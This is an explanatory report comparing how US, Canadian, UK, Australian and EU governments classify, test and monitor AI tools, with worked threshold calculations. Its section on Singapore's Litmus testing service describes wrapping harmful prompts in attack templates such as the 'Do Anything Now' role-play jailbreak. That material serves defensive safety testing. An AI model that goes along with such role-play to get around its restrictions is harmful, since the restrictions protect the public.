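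Some agencies met the April deadline by adding safeguards, and others by changing a use's status. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had completed the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

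The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. The change may well have been right, but the laboratory should rate particular uses of Copilot, not the product.

Waivers were rare, and the Energy Department was one of the few agencies FedScoop found using one. It waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had rated the tool not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. A government-wide total is hard to establish because OMB's inventory form has no separate field for waivers. Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a use is easier than waiving a requirement.

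The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already used the "determined not high-impact" label heavily in January. FedScoop reported that DHS applied it to ELITE, a Palantir tool that generates leads, because the output was "limited to normalized address data". But an address could be a principal basis for deciding which home officers visit.

DHS did not publish its updated inventory until July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes:

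- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had published earlier.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. Its risk information disappeared too.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool had been in use since June 2025. The previous inventory had it in development.
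- ICE retired an AI tool for screening résumés, which it had rated high-impact. A month later, OPM advised agencies that such tools generally aren't.

Moving a tool back to pilot status is legitimate if the agency also reduces the tool's scale and sets an end date. If only the label changes, people face the same tool with fewer safeguards. The inventory doesn't show which happened with the licence-plate tool. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

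M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a misclassified tool would need some other law to challenge it. OMB can ask an agency for its determinations, and chief AI officers can reverse them. An agency's inspector general can also investigate. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general examined a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said it was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. Fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency had also left the pilot out of its inventory, so outsiders could not have found the mistake there. The agency has agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

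## How other governments match requirements to risk

Canada's rules cover any system that helps an official make a decision about someone, which avoids much of the argument over "a principal basis". Each system's score on a questionnaire then determines its requirements. The UK relies mainly on principles, Australia screens uses and assesses the riskier ones in full, and the European Union (EU) lists high-risk uses in law.

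### What Canada's directive covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* gives 24 June 2025 as the date of the latest amendments. The directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

Canada's directive on automated decisions covers tools that only assist an official. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explicitly includes software that summarises client information for officers who determine eligibility. It also includes recommendations, scores and résumé screening, even when an officer makes the final decision. Pilots are covered if their outputs contribute to decisions about real people, whereas US agencies can exempt small, time-limited pilots.

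The directive doesn't cover software that checks whether a form is complete or chatbots that direct people to government websites, so departments don't have to assess them. A chatbot that explains who qualifies for a benefit is as hard to classify under the directive as under the US rules. The directive also doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits.

### How answers become a score

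A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final version. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the scoring rules as of May 2026:

1. Add up the answers to 65 questions about risk. The maximum is 169 points.
2. Add up the answers to 41 questions about mitigation, such as audit trails and privacy measures. The maximum is 77 points. If the project scores at least 80% of this, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the risk score.
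3. Divide the result by 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

A tool with 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, so it scores 53% and lands in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The remaining 15 mitigation points don't lower the score further. Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department can earn the deduction without consulting anyone if it does well enough on the other questions.

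The weights also produce some odd results. Questions about the data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for effects on people. Even a system with the maximum score for both its effects and the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 26 more from other areas to reach Level III. A benefits tool would probably get many of those points because it handles personal and medical data.

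Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions it favors teams that know less. For example, a team that hasn't found out whether a decision's effects are reversible will get a lower risk score than a team that knows they are not.

A published assessment shows how much depends on how a team interprets the questions. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant for officials who resolve public servants' pay problems. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, on which the tool received 54 of a possible 126 risk points and 38 of a possible 46 mitigation points. It therefore earned the deduction and scored about 36%. It would have been Level II even without the deduction.

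When the questionnaire asked how the decision would affect people's economic interests, the team chose "little to no impact" and wrote about cost savings from using AI. But a wrong decision about pay can leave someone underpaid. A "moderate" answer would probably have added only one point, so this didn't affect the level. Small differences matter more near a boundary. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a tool used in Employment Insurance 30 points, or 24% of the old maximum, which is three points short of Level II.

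### From a level to a list of duties

The table shows how the main duties increase with the level. The peer-review row follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, so the adopted wording may differ in detail.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
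|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with separate reports |
| Notice that a system makes or assists the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Published general account | Also an individual explanation of any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | The system may decide; staff can override it | Same as Level I | A person must make the final decision | Same as Level III |
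| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Peer review is the main check on the score. Reviewers first compare the answers with the evidence, and if the assessment needs correcting, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. Level I systems don't get this check, although a department that has underestimated the risk would need it most there. Departments also choose their own reviewers, though the guide recommends outside experts and warns against departments reviewing each other's systems.

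### The UK's principles and legal duties

The UK's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for government, including using AI lawfully and securely, understanding its limitations, and keeping "meaningful human control at the right stages". Departments decide how to apply the principles. For example, one department could require caseworkers to read every file in full and another could have them check a sample of summaries, and they could both say they were following the principle on human control.

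The binding requirements come mostly from general law. A department must complete a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk. It must also consider how its policies affect groups protected by equality law.

Data protection law lets people ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision when a "solely automated" decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the limits on making such decisions but keeps safeguards. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from LOTI, London's public-sector innovation office, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that the review must be more than a "token gesture".

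Organisations often misjudge whether a tool supports decisions or makes them. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it looked at believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making solely automated decisions in practice. Its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) also refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. A benefits department could make the same mistake if its caseworkers routinely accept what a summary implies.

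### Australia's screening test and impact assessment

Australia's binding rules for its federal agencies are in the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which the Digital Transformation Agency manages. They are separate from the industry department's guidance for organisations in general. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025, with most duties for individual uses of AI phased in during 2026. The policy does not cover the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community.

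An agency first screens each use against criteria that include whether AI will materially influence administrative decisions, whether it could cause more than insignificant harm, and whether the public will deal with it directly without a person reviewing the output. If a use meets any of the criteria, the agency must name someone accountable for it, record it in an internal register and assess its impact.

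To begin the assessment, the agency rates the likelihood and consequences of different kinds of harm. If every risk is low, it can stop there. Otherwise it completes a fuller assessment of matters such as fairness, reliability, privacy and ways to contest a decision. High-risk uses need senior oversight and regular review. The ratings guide the agency's judgement, whereas in Canada a total score automatically produces a list of controls.

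From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty also applies where software does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that could significantly affect someone, so it may cover AI summaries. But claimants won't be able to tell from a general statement in a privacy policy whether AI summarised their own files.

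### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities intend to use it to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments on which EU negotiators reached provisional agreement in 2026, moves the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. Under the original Act, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner.

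The Act puts duties on both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own tool may have both sets of duties. Providers must manage risks, document the system and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A guide to recruitment tools by the law firm Ropes & Gray lists deployers' duties, which include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it and keeping its logs. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

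Public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer organisation, describes this as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. An agency could therefore complete the form without asking benefit claimants how a mistake would affect them.

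However, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which can be the case if it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider makes this judgement and must document it. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their health or finances.

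A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Thomson Reuters' *Workplace AI* (2026) explains that a recruitment system may still be high-risk if it materially influences the process by ranking, flagging or steering. EU data protection law applies separately. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to a written summary.

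### One benefit-summary tool under four regimes

Consider an LLM that summarises applications for a disability benefit. It gives no score or recommendation, and a caseworker decides each claim.

| Regime | Is the tool covered? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Published and scored assessment, notice to applicants and a route to challenge decisions; from Level II, peer review and individual explanations of refusals; from Level III, a human final decision |
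| UK | Yes, under general law; the register applies if the tool significantly influences decisions | Data protection assessment, attention to equality, a public record, and either meaningful human involvement or the safeguards for automated decisions |
| Australia | Yes, if it materially influences decisions | Accountable owner, internal register entry and impact assessment, with senior oversight if the risk is high |
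| EU, from December 2027 | Yes, unless the exception applies | Competent human oversight, monitoring, logs, a fundamental rights assessment, notice to applicants and registration |

In the United States, the tool would need all seven minimum practices if the summary is a principal basis for the caseworker's decision, and none otherwise.

The EU classification is the most uncertain of the four. The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching and text processing as examples of preparatory tasks, and a provider could argue that summarising belongs with them. But a caseworker using an index still has to read the documents, while a summary determines which facts the caseworker sees first. If caseworkers routinely base decisions on the summary, the tool materially influences the outcome and should count as high-risk. The tool may also count as profiling if it infers how severe someone's disability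 is.

Canada already runs a Claim Summary Tool, which summarises medical and service records for officials deciding disability claims and links the summary to the original documents. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers this tool. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) covers another summary tool, for officers who handle employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers.

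Veterans Affairs Canada has added a guardrail against the worst type of error, wrongly refusing a claim. The department says an official can approve a claim from the summary without reading every document, but must review the whole file manually before refusing one. If the summary omits a medical letter that supports the claim, the official should find it before the veteran loses the benefit.

The rule gives less protection against wrong approvals. If the summary leaves out evidence against a claim, the official may approve the claim without opening the document, and the veteran has no reason to appeal. Depending on how the department sets payments, an omission could also make an approved payment too low. The department may reasonably consider these errors less harmful than wrongful refusals, but it should still check a sample of approvals against the full files.

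Unlike the UK Home Office, the department tells applicants in the decision letter if it used the tool, and they can request a copy of the summary.

The department tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it, and considers the summaries accurate and reliable, but its public explanation gives no error rate. None of the four regimes sets a maximum share of faulty summaries or a minimum time for reading a file, so the agency has to set those limits itself.

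### Public registers of algorithmic tools

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. The record describes what the tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the department has identified. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than statute, and later extended it to public bodies that deliver services.

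Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 records as of January, almost a year after the mandate. More have followed, but nobody outside government knows how many tools should be there, so the number of records can't show the rate of compliance. To measure that rate, an auditor would need to compare the register with departments' contracts and internal lists.

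Canada published an early version of a government-wide AI register in November 2025. It compiled the register from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. This was quick, but the register will miss tools that nobody had assessed or asked about. The government plans to replace it with an improved version that it will update regularly.

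Australia requires agencies to publish a general statement about how they use AI, but their registers of individual uses are internal. In the EU, public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in a central database. Its entries will be public, except those on law enforcement, migration and border control. A person refused a benefit could therefore learn about the tool involved more easily than a person refused asylum could.

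### How each design can fail

Canada's questionnaire gives the same level to any two projects with the same answers. But teams can answer differently, and a team that wants a lower level can see from the scoring rules which answers to change. The published assessments don't show how often teams change answers for this reason.

The questionnaire's best safeguard is that its answers are published with the score, so anyone can read the pay team's answer about economic interests and disagree with it. Canada could reduce the incentive to underestimate risk by sending a random sample of Level I projects to peer review, and by giving unknown risks a high score until someone investigates them.

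A legal definition can cover a new kind of tool without anyone rewriting a questionnaire. But when classification depends on a phrase such as "materially influence", two agencies with the same software can reach opposite conclusions and face very different requirements. As with the US test, the right answer depends on how staff use the tool, so an agency should recheck its classification when workloads change.

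EU law has an advantage over internal government policy because regulators and courts can challenge a system's risk classification. Its penalties may be weaker for public bodies than for companies, since each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own authorities.

The UK's principles let a department choose controls that suit the work, but they are hard to enforce because they rarely require a specific action. Open Rights Group has accused the Home Office of ignoring the Playbook, and the Home Office could reply that its caseworkers remain in control. A department can make a principle enforceable by turning it into a specific rule, like the Canadian veterans' department's rule on refusals, and publishing how often staff follow it.

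## Testing, thresholds and monitoring

Governments require agencies to test and supervise risky tools, but mostly leave them to decide how many mistakes are too many. An agency can get from a risk assessment to actual settings in seven steps:

1. List the harms that the use case could cause.
2. Assign a guardrail to each harm. If a harm has none, add one or have a named official accept the risk.
3. Build a test set from realistic requests, such as past letters, website searches and call-centre questions. Include plenty of ordinary requests, because attacks alone can't reveal false blocks.
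4. Run the test set through the complete system, with its system prompt, documents and filters.
5. Set pass marks and compare the results with them.
6. Launch to a limited group.
7. Monitor live use, and repeat the tests after every change.

A general checklist is a good starting point for an agency's list of harms. One example is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, the kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. The agency then has to add the harms specific to its own use, such as a summary that leaves out a medical letter.

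Teams can set pass marks before testing or after seeing the first results. Under *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, teams write down their targets during planning, and senior officials later decide from the evidence whether to launch. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), an account of testing at Singapore's GovTech, suggests using the first results as a baseline, because no industry standard defines "safe enough". A baseline helps when nobody knows what is achievable, but a team that has spent months on a tool will be tempted to accept whatever it scores. It makes sense to fix the limits for serious harms in advance and use a baseline for the rest.

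The pass mark also determines the size of the test set. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers contain a serious error, an agency needs about 300 tests with no serious errors, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. If one test fails, it needs about 470 in total. A limited launch can also be too small to reveal rare faults. GOV.UK Chat's app pilot received 2,670 questions, so a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would have had less than a one-in-four chance of appearing.

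### Litmus: testing one application

GovTech's Litmus service tests an application by sending it requests it should refuse and counting how often it refuses them. GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* (2025) labelled the service a proof of concept. Thian describes it as the testing counterpart to the Sentinel filters in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*.

Litmus grew out of a pilot on two chatbots that were about to open to the public. Goh and colleagues sorted the harms into three groups: undesirable content, specialised advice (legal, financial or medical) and political content. They included specialised advice because people may act on unqualified guidance if it comes from a government chatbot. Teams choose the tests that fit their application, so a team testing a biology tutor would skip the medical ones.

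The team assembled 1,600 basic prompts, some in Singlish, including questions about which ten stocks to buy and whether two common medicines are safe together. It then inserted these prompts into attack templates to produce 33,600 harder ones. GovTech Singapore's *How It Works* (2025) lists one such template, "Do Anything Now", under a fourth category, security. The template uses role-play to try to get around the model's restrictions.

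Litmus, GovTech's testing service, sends each prompt to the finished application and evaluates only the reply, so the result reflects the model, system prompt, documents and filters together. In the pilot, an LLM judged whether each reply was a refusal, which worked better than other methods such as searching for phrases like "I cannot". The safety score is the number of safe replies divided by the number of prompts. Developers can have Litmus repeat the tests whenever they change the code.

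Goh and colleagues report that the tests exposed risks early enough for the teams to deal with them before launch, but they published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the chatbots improved. The pilot also did not cover multi-turn conversations, and 21 versions of one prompt are weaker evidence than 21 separate requests.

Counting refusals can mislead too. A chatbot that refused everything would score 100%, and a curt refusal to someone in distress could count as a success. Goh and colleagues stress that the score does not measure usefulness. The four standard categories also don't cover whether answers about the agency's own services are right, so a chatbot could pass them all and still quote last year's fee. Teams can add tests that simulate their own users, and a public service should use these to check accuracy.

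### Amsterdam: comparing models before choosing one

Amsterdam's "Grip on LLMs" framework, published in August 2026, helps Dutch public bodies decide which model to build on. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models on six dimensions: factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. It also tested the models on two tasks, simplifying official Dutch and summarising.

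The nine city experts who advised on what to measure gave most weight to energy use and social bias, but 429 users of the city's internal chatbot cared far more about quality and factuality. An agency's ranking of models could therefore depend on whether it asks experts or users.

The factuality score combines three sets of 100 questions, which GPT-4o translated from English. For honesty, the researchers had various LLMs generate Dutch prompts from examples, then checked and corrected them by hand. The final 530 are prompts that a model should not simply answer, for instance because they contain a false premise or need recent information. One question was who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, although there had not been one. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, named a man, Dries van Agt, before correcting itself. Three LLMs judged whether each reply acknowledged the problem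 with the prompt.

The table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three columns are parts of the honesty score.

| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Needs recent information | False premise | Needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
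| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

GPT-5 showed the most knowledge, but its answers rarely acknowledged its limits. Samson and colleagues say it had the lowest honesty score, but four smaller models scored lower in their full results. Even the best model, GPT-4o, acknowledged the problem in fewer than half of the cases. All these models are now at least a generation old. The researchers also gave them no instructions from an agency and turned reasoning off or as low as it would go, so a live assistant with a good system prompt might do better.

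The bias results depended heavily on wording. In simulated hiring decisions, Google's Gemma 3 27B showed a 23-percentage-point gap between genders when the prompt stated the applicant's gender, and no gap when only a name implied it. An agency that tested only one wording could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

In 18 interviews, city staff said that raw benchmark scores meant little to them, so the public overview converts factuality and honesty scores to a five-level scale. The scale is easier to read but can exaggerate small differences. Mistral Large 3 is at level 4 for factuality with 0.71, while Mistral Small 24B is at level 3 with 0.70. The levels for summarising can instead hide differences, because 21 of the 30 scored models reached the top one. The summarising test compares summaries of translated news articles with reference summaries, so it is a poor guide to whether a model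 will omit a decisive fact from a case file.

The framework tests neither resistance to attacks nor answers drawn from an agency's own documents. Samson and colleagues recommend using it to make a shortlist. The agency still has to test the application it builds.

### The cost rule for a threshold

Once a filter is in place, the agency has to choose the score at which it blocks. Let F be the cost of a false block, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a text is harmful. Blocking the text has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the block is a mistake only if the text was acceptable. Passing it has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is cheaper when

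pM > (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. A team that leaves a filter at 0.5 has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the agency doesn't have to put a value on either error by itself. It can decide how many acceptable requests it would be willing to block to stop one harmful request. If it decides on 19, the threshold is 0.05.

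The official accountable for the service should decide the acceptable ratio of false blocks to misses, since it concerns what the public should have to tolerate. Complaints staff can explain what a false block does to a claimant, and lawyers and safety specialists can describe the damage from a miss. Engineers then turn the ratio into a threshold and report how many people it would block each week. The supplier should not choose the ratio, because a harmful answer could embarrass it, while false blocks mostly affect the agency and its users. The agency should record the ratio and the reasons for it so that an auditor can question them.

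Human review is a third option. Suppose each review carries a loss of R, on the same scale as F and M, and the reviewer is always right. Review is then better than passing the text when pM > R, and better than blocking it when (1 − p)F > R. With F = 1, M = 19 and R = 0.2, the system should send a person the texts that score between about 0.01 and 0.8. For a live chatbot, R is much higher because the user has to wait.

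This assumes that the filter's scores are calibrated. Suppose 1,000 requests score about 0.05 but only 10 are harmful. If a miss is weighted 19 and a false block 1, passing them all gives a loss of 190 and blocking them all gives a loss of 990. The rule would block them all, at about five times the loss. Scores that are too low cause the opposite error. If a fifth of the texts scoring 0.03 are harmful, the filter will still pass them all.

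Scores are often too high because the developer calibrated the filter on a set with a far larger share of harmful texts than real traffic contains. If half the texts in that set were harmful, compared with 2% of live requests, the odds that a live request is harmful, p ÷ (1 − p), are 49 times lower than its score implies. A score of 0.5 then means a real probability of 2%. An agency that wants to block requests with a real probability of 5% or more would need a threshold of about 0.72, and entering 0.05 would block far too much. This correction works only if the harmful and the acceptable texts in live use resemble those in the calibration set.

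An agency can also choose a threshold without relying on calibration. It labels a random sample of live requests, tries each possible threshold on it, and picks the one with the lowest F × false blocks + M × misses, where F and M are the weights given to each false block and each miss.

### Logs, retesting and stopping rules

To investigate a bad answer, an agency needs to know which versions of the model, system prompt and documents produced it. The log should record these versions, along with the retrieved passages, the filter scores and any correction by a reviewer. Staff should regularly label a random sample of both blocked and passed requests, because they will never see what the filter missed if they look only at what it flagged.

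An agency should rerun the whole test set whenever the model, the system prompt, the documents or a filter changes. Litmus can run tests at every code change, but that would miss a supplier's unannounced update, which leaves the agency's code unchanged. The agency therefore needs scheduled tests too.

A stopping rule sets in advance when the agency will restrict a tool or switch it off. Suppose 9% of a chatbot's answers are faulty at launch and staff check a random 200 each week, so they should expect to find about 18 faulty answers. If the agency investigates whenever they find 27 or more, chance alone will cause roughly one false alarm a year. The rule would detect a doubling of the error rate within a week about 96% of the time. A rise to 12% would trigger an investigation in only about three weeks out of ten, so smaller increases take longer to detect.

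Some events, such as a chatbot showing one person's record to another, should stop a tool immediately. Before launch, the agency has to name who can switch the tool off, including at night, and what people will use instead.

### Missing incident reports in veterans' health care

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave health staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that they could use with patient information. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that nobody could measure how much staff used the tools for clinical work. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in a collection, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes or summarising care.

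The inspectors searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the form had no category for AI and AI-written notes had no label. Someone reporting a harmful error might not know that a chat tool had caused it. VA OIG had warned in January that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

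The department rated a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact and applied the required safeguards. It did not give the chat tools that rating, although staff used them to write similar notes. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text. One leader said the policy was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That reflects a White House instruction to remove needless bureaucracy, but a doctor who corrects one bad note can't see that colleagues elsewhere are correcting the same error.

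VA OIG cites a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5% in AI-written clinical notes. The researchers considered 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions major. These rates may not apply to VA's tools, and VA had no process for checking whether they did. VA has since agreed to add AI to its incident reports and to develop rules for clinical use, with a target of April 2027.

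### When prompts and outputs become records

Some logs are also official records, which US agencies may not delete freely. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 3.4 million people across the federal government were using AI in May, so keeping every prompt would create an enormous archive. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, using AI does not in itself create a record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether staff rely on it for a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system for official business.

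In one example from the National Archives, an employee asks an AI tool some early questions for a white paper, changes topic, and never uses or shares the answers. The exchange is probably not a record, even if the tool has kept it. In the other example, an agency logs all its employees' AI use, and one person's log becomes a record when security staff extract it for an investigation.

An AI summary that an official relies on to decide a benefit claim should clearly count as a record, but how long the agency must keep it is less clear. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency might classify the summary this way and delete it once the decision letter is ready, and then nobody could compare the two on appeal. The National Archives also expects records policies to protect the rights of the people affected, which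 is a good reason to keep the summary on the case file at least until any appeal is over.

The guidance lists five common uses of AI: research, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and editing. It does not discuss public chatbots, so an agency that runs one should ask its records officer how long to keep the conversations.

### Should governments publish their prompts?

A system prompt can determine what a public service will discuss and which considerations it puts first. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, argues that such prompts work like policy and need public oversight. Agencies would keep them in a shared repository that records who wrote each version, what changed and why. In the strictest version, organisations representing affected groups could block a prompt until a review had dealt with their objection.

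In a small pilot, an LLM answered 50 dilemmas about street design by favouring cars, favouring walking and public transport, or proposing a compromise. It proposed a compromise 24% of the time with a prompt by a single author, and 48–52% of the time with prompts from a collection written by community groups and others. The model and dilemmas were the same. This supports the claim that a prompt's author can influence results, but it does not show that compromises are better or that publishing prompts improves them. The pilot also reported faster handling of harmful outputs, but the incidents were simulated.

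Publishing system prompts could help attackers, and some prompts contain sensitive details about how an agency works. Mushkani suggests disclosing in stages. For example, an agency might publish a prompt's change log but restrict access to the text. The security objection is weaker for public chatbots, whose system prompts may leak anyway. A published change log would have shown whether officials rewrote America.gov's instructions after its answer about the 2020 election, though not whether they changed a separate filter.

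### Three uses worked through

For a **staff drafting assistant**, the main harms are invented citations and personal data that the task doesn't need. The agency could build its test set from 300 past drafting jobs and use software to check that every cited source exists. A personal-data filter can mask names instead of blocking the request, so a mistake delays the officer only briefly. If the agency considers a leaked name four times as bad as a name masked by mistake, the threshold for masking is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2.

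Filter thresholds do little for a tool that summarises benefit files, because the worst harm is an omission. The agency could have officials read 300 closed files, list the facts that decided each case, and check whether the tool's summaries include them. If the tool did no better than the Home Office's pilot, where specialists removed 9% of summaries, it would fail any strict pass mark. The agency would then have to rely on officials reading the file, and test whether they catch planted errors. It could withdraw the tool if they caught fewer than 80% of them.

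A public chatbot needs several thresholds. If a wrong answer about eligibility is nine times as bad as no answer, the system should replace an answer with a link to the official page once the probability that it is unsupported exceeds 0.1. Turning away a genuine question may be four times as bad as answering an off-topic one, in which case the system should refuse only when the probability that a request is off-topic exceeds 0.8. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a 0.01 probability that the person needs it may be enough to show it. The test set should include the same questions in many wordings, including those of people who write little English.

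The cost ratios in this table are invented for illustration, and the thresholds assume calibrated scores. A real agency would have to justify its own ratios and thresholds.

| Use | Guardrail | Reason | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Mask personal data above 0.2 | A leak is worse than a name masked by mistake, but the officer can fix either quickly | Details can identify someone without a name |
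| Drafting assistant | Software checks that sources exist; the author reads them | Invented citations look real | A real source may not support the claim |
| Benefit summary | Flag violent content but don't block it | Case files describe abuse for good reasons | Staff may learn to ignore the flags |
| Benefit summary | Official reads the whole file before any refusal | Nothing in a summary reveals an omission | Wrong approvals; skimming under time pressure |
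| Benefit summary | Keep the summary on the case file and disclose it | Claimants can compare it with the evidence | Many people never appeal |
| Public chatbot | Official sources only; link instead of an answer above 0.1 | A wrong answer may stop someone applying | The search may miss an exception |
| Public chatbot | Block off-topic requests above 0.8 | Refusing a genuine question does more harm than a poem | Some embarrassing replies |
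| Public chatbot | Show a crisis line above 0.01 | An unnecessary one costs little | The filter may miss indirect or local expressions of distress |
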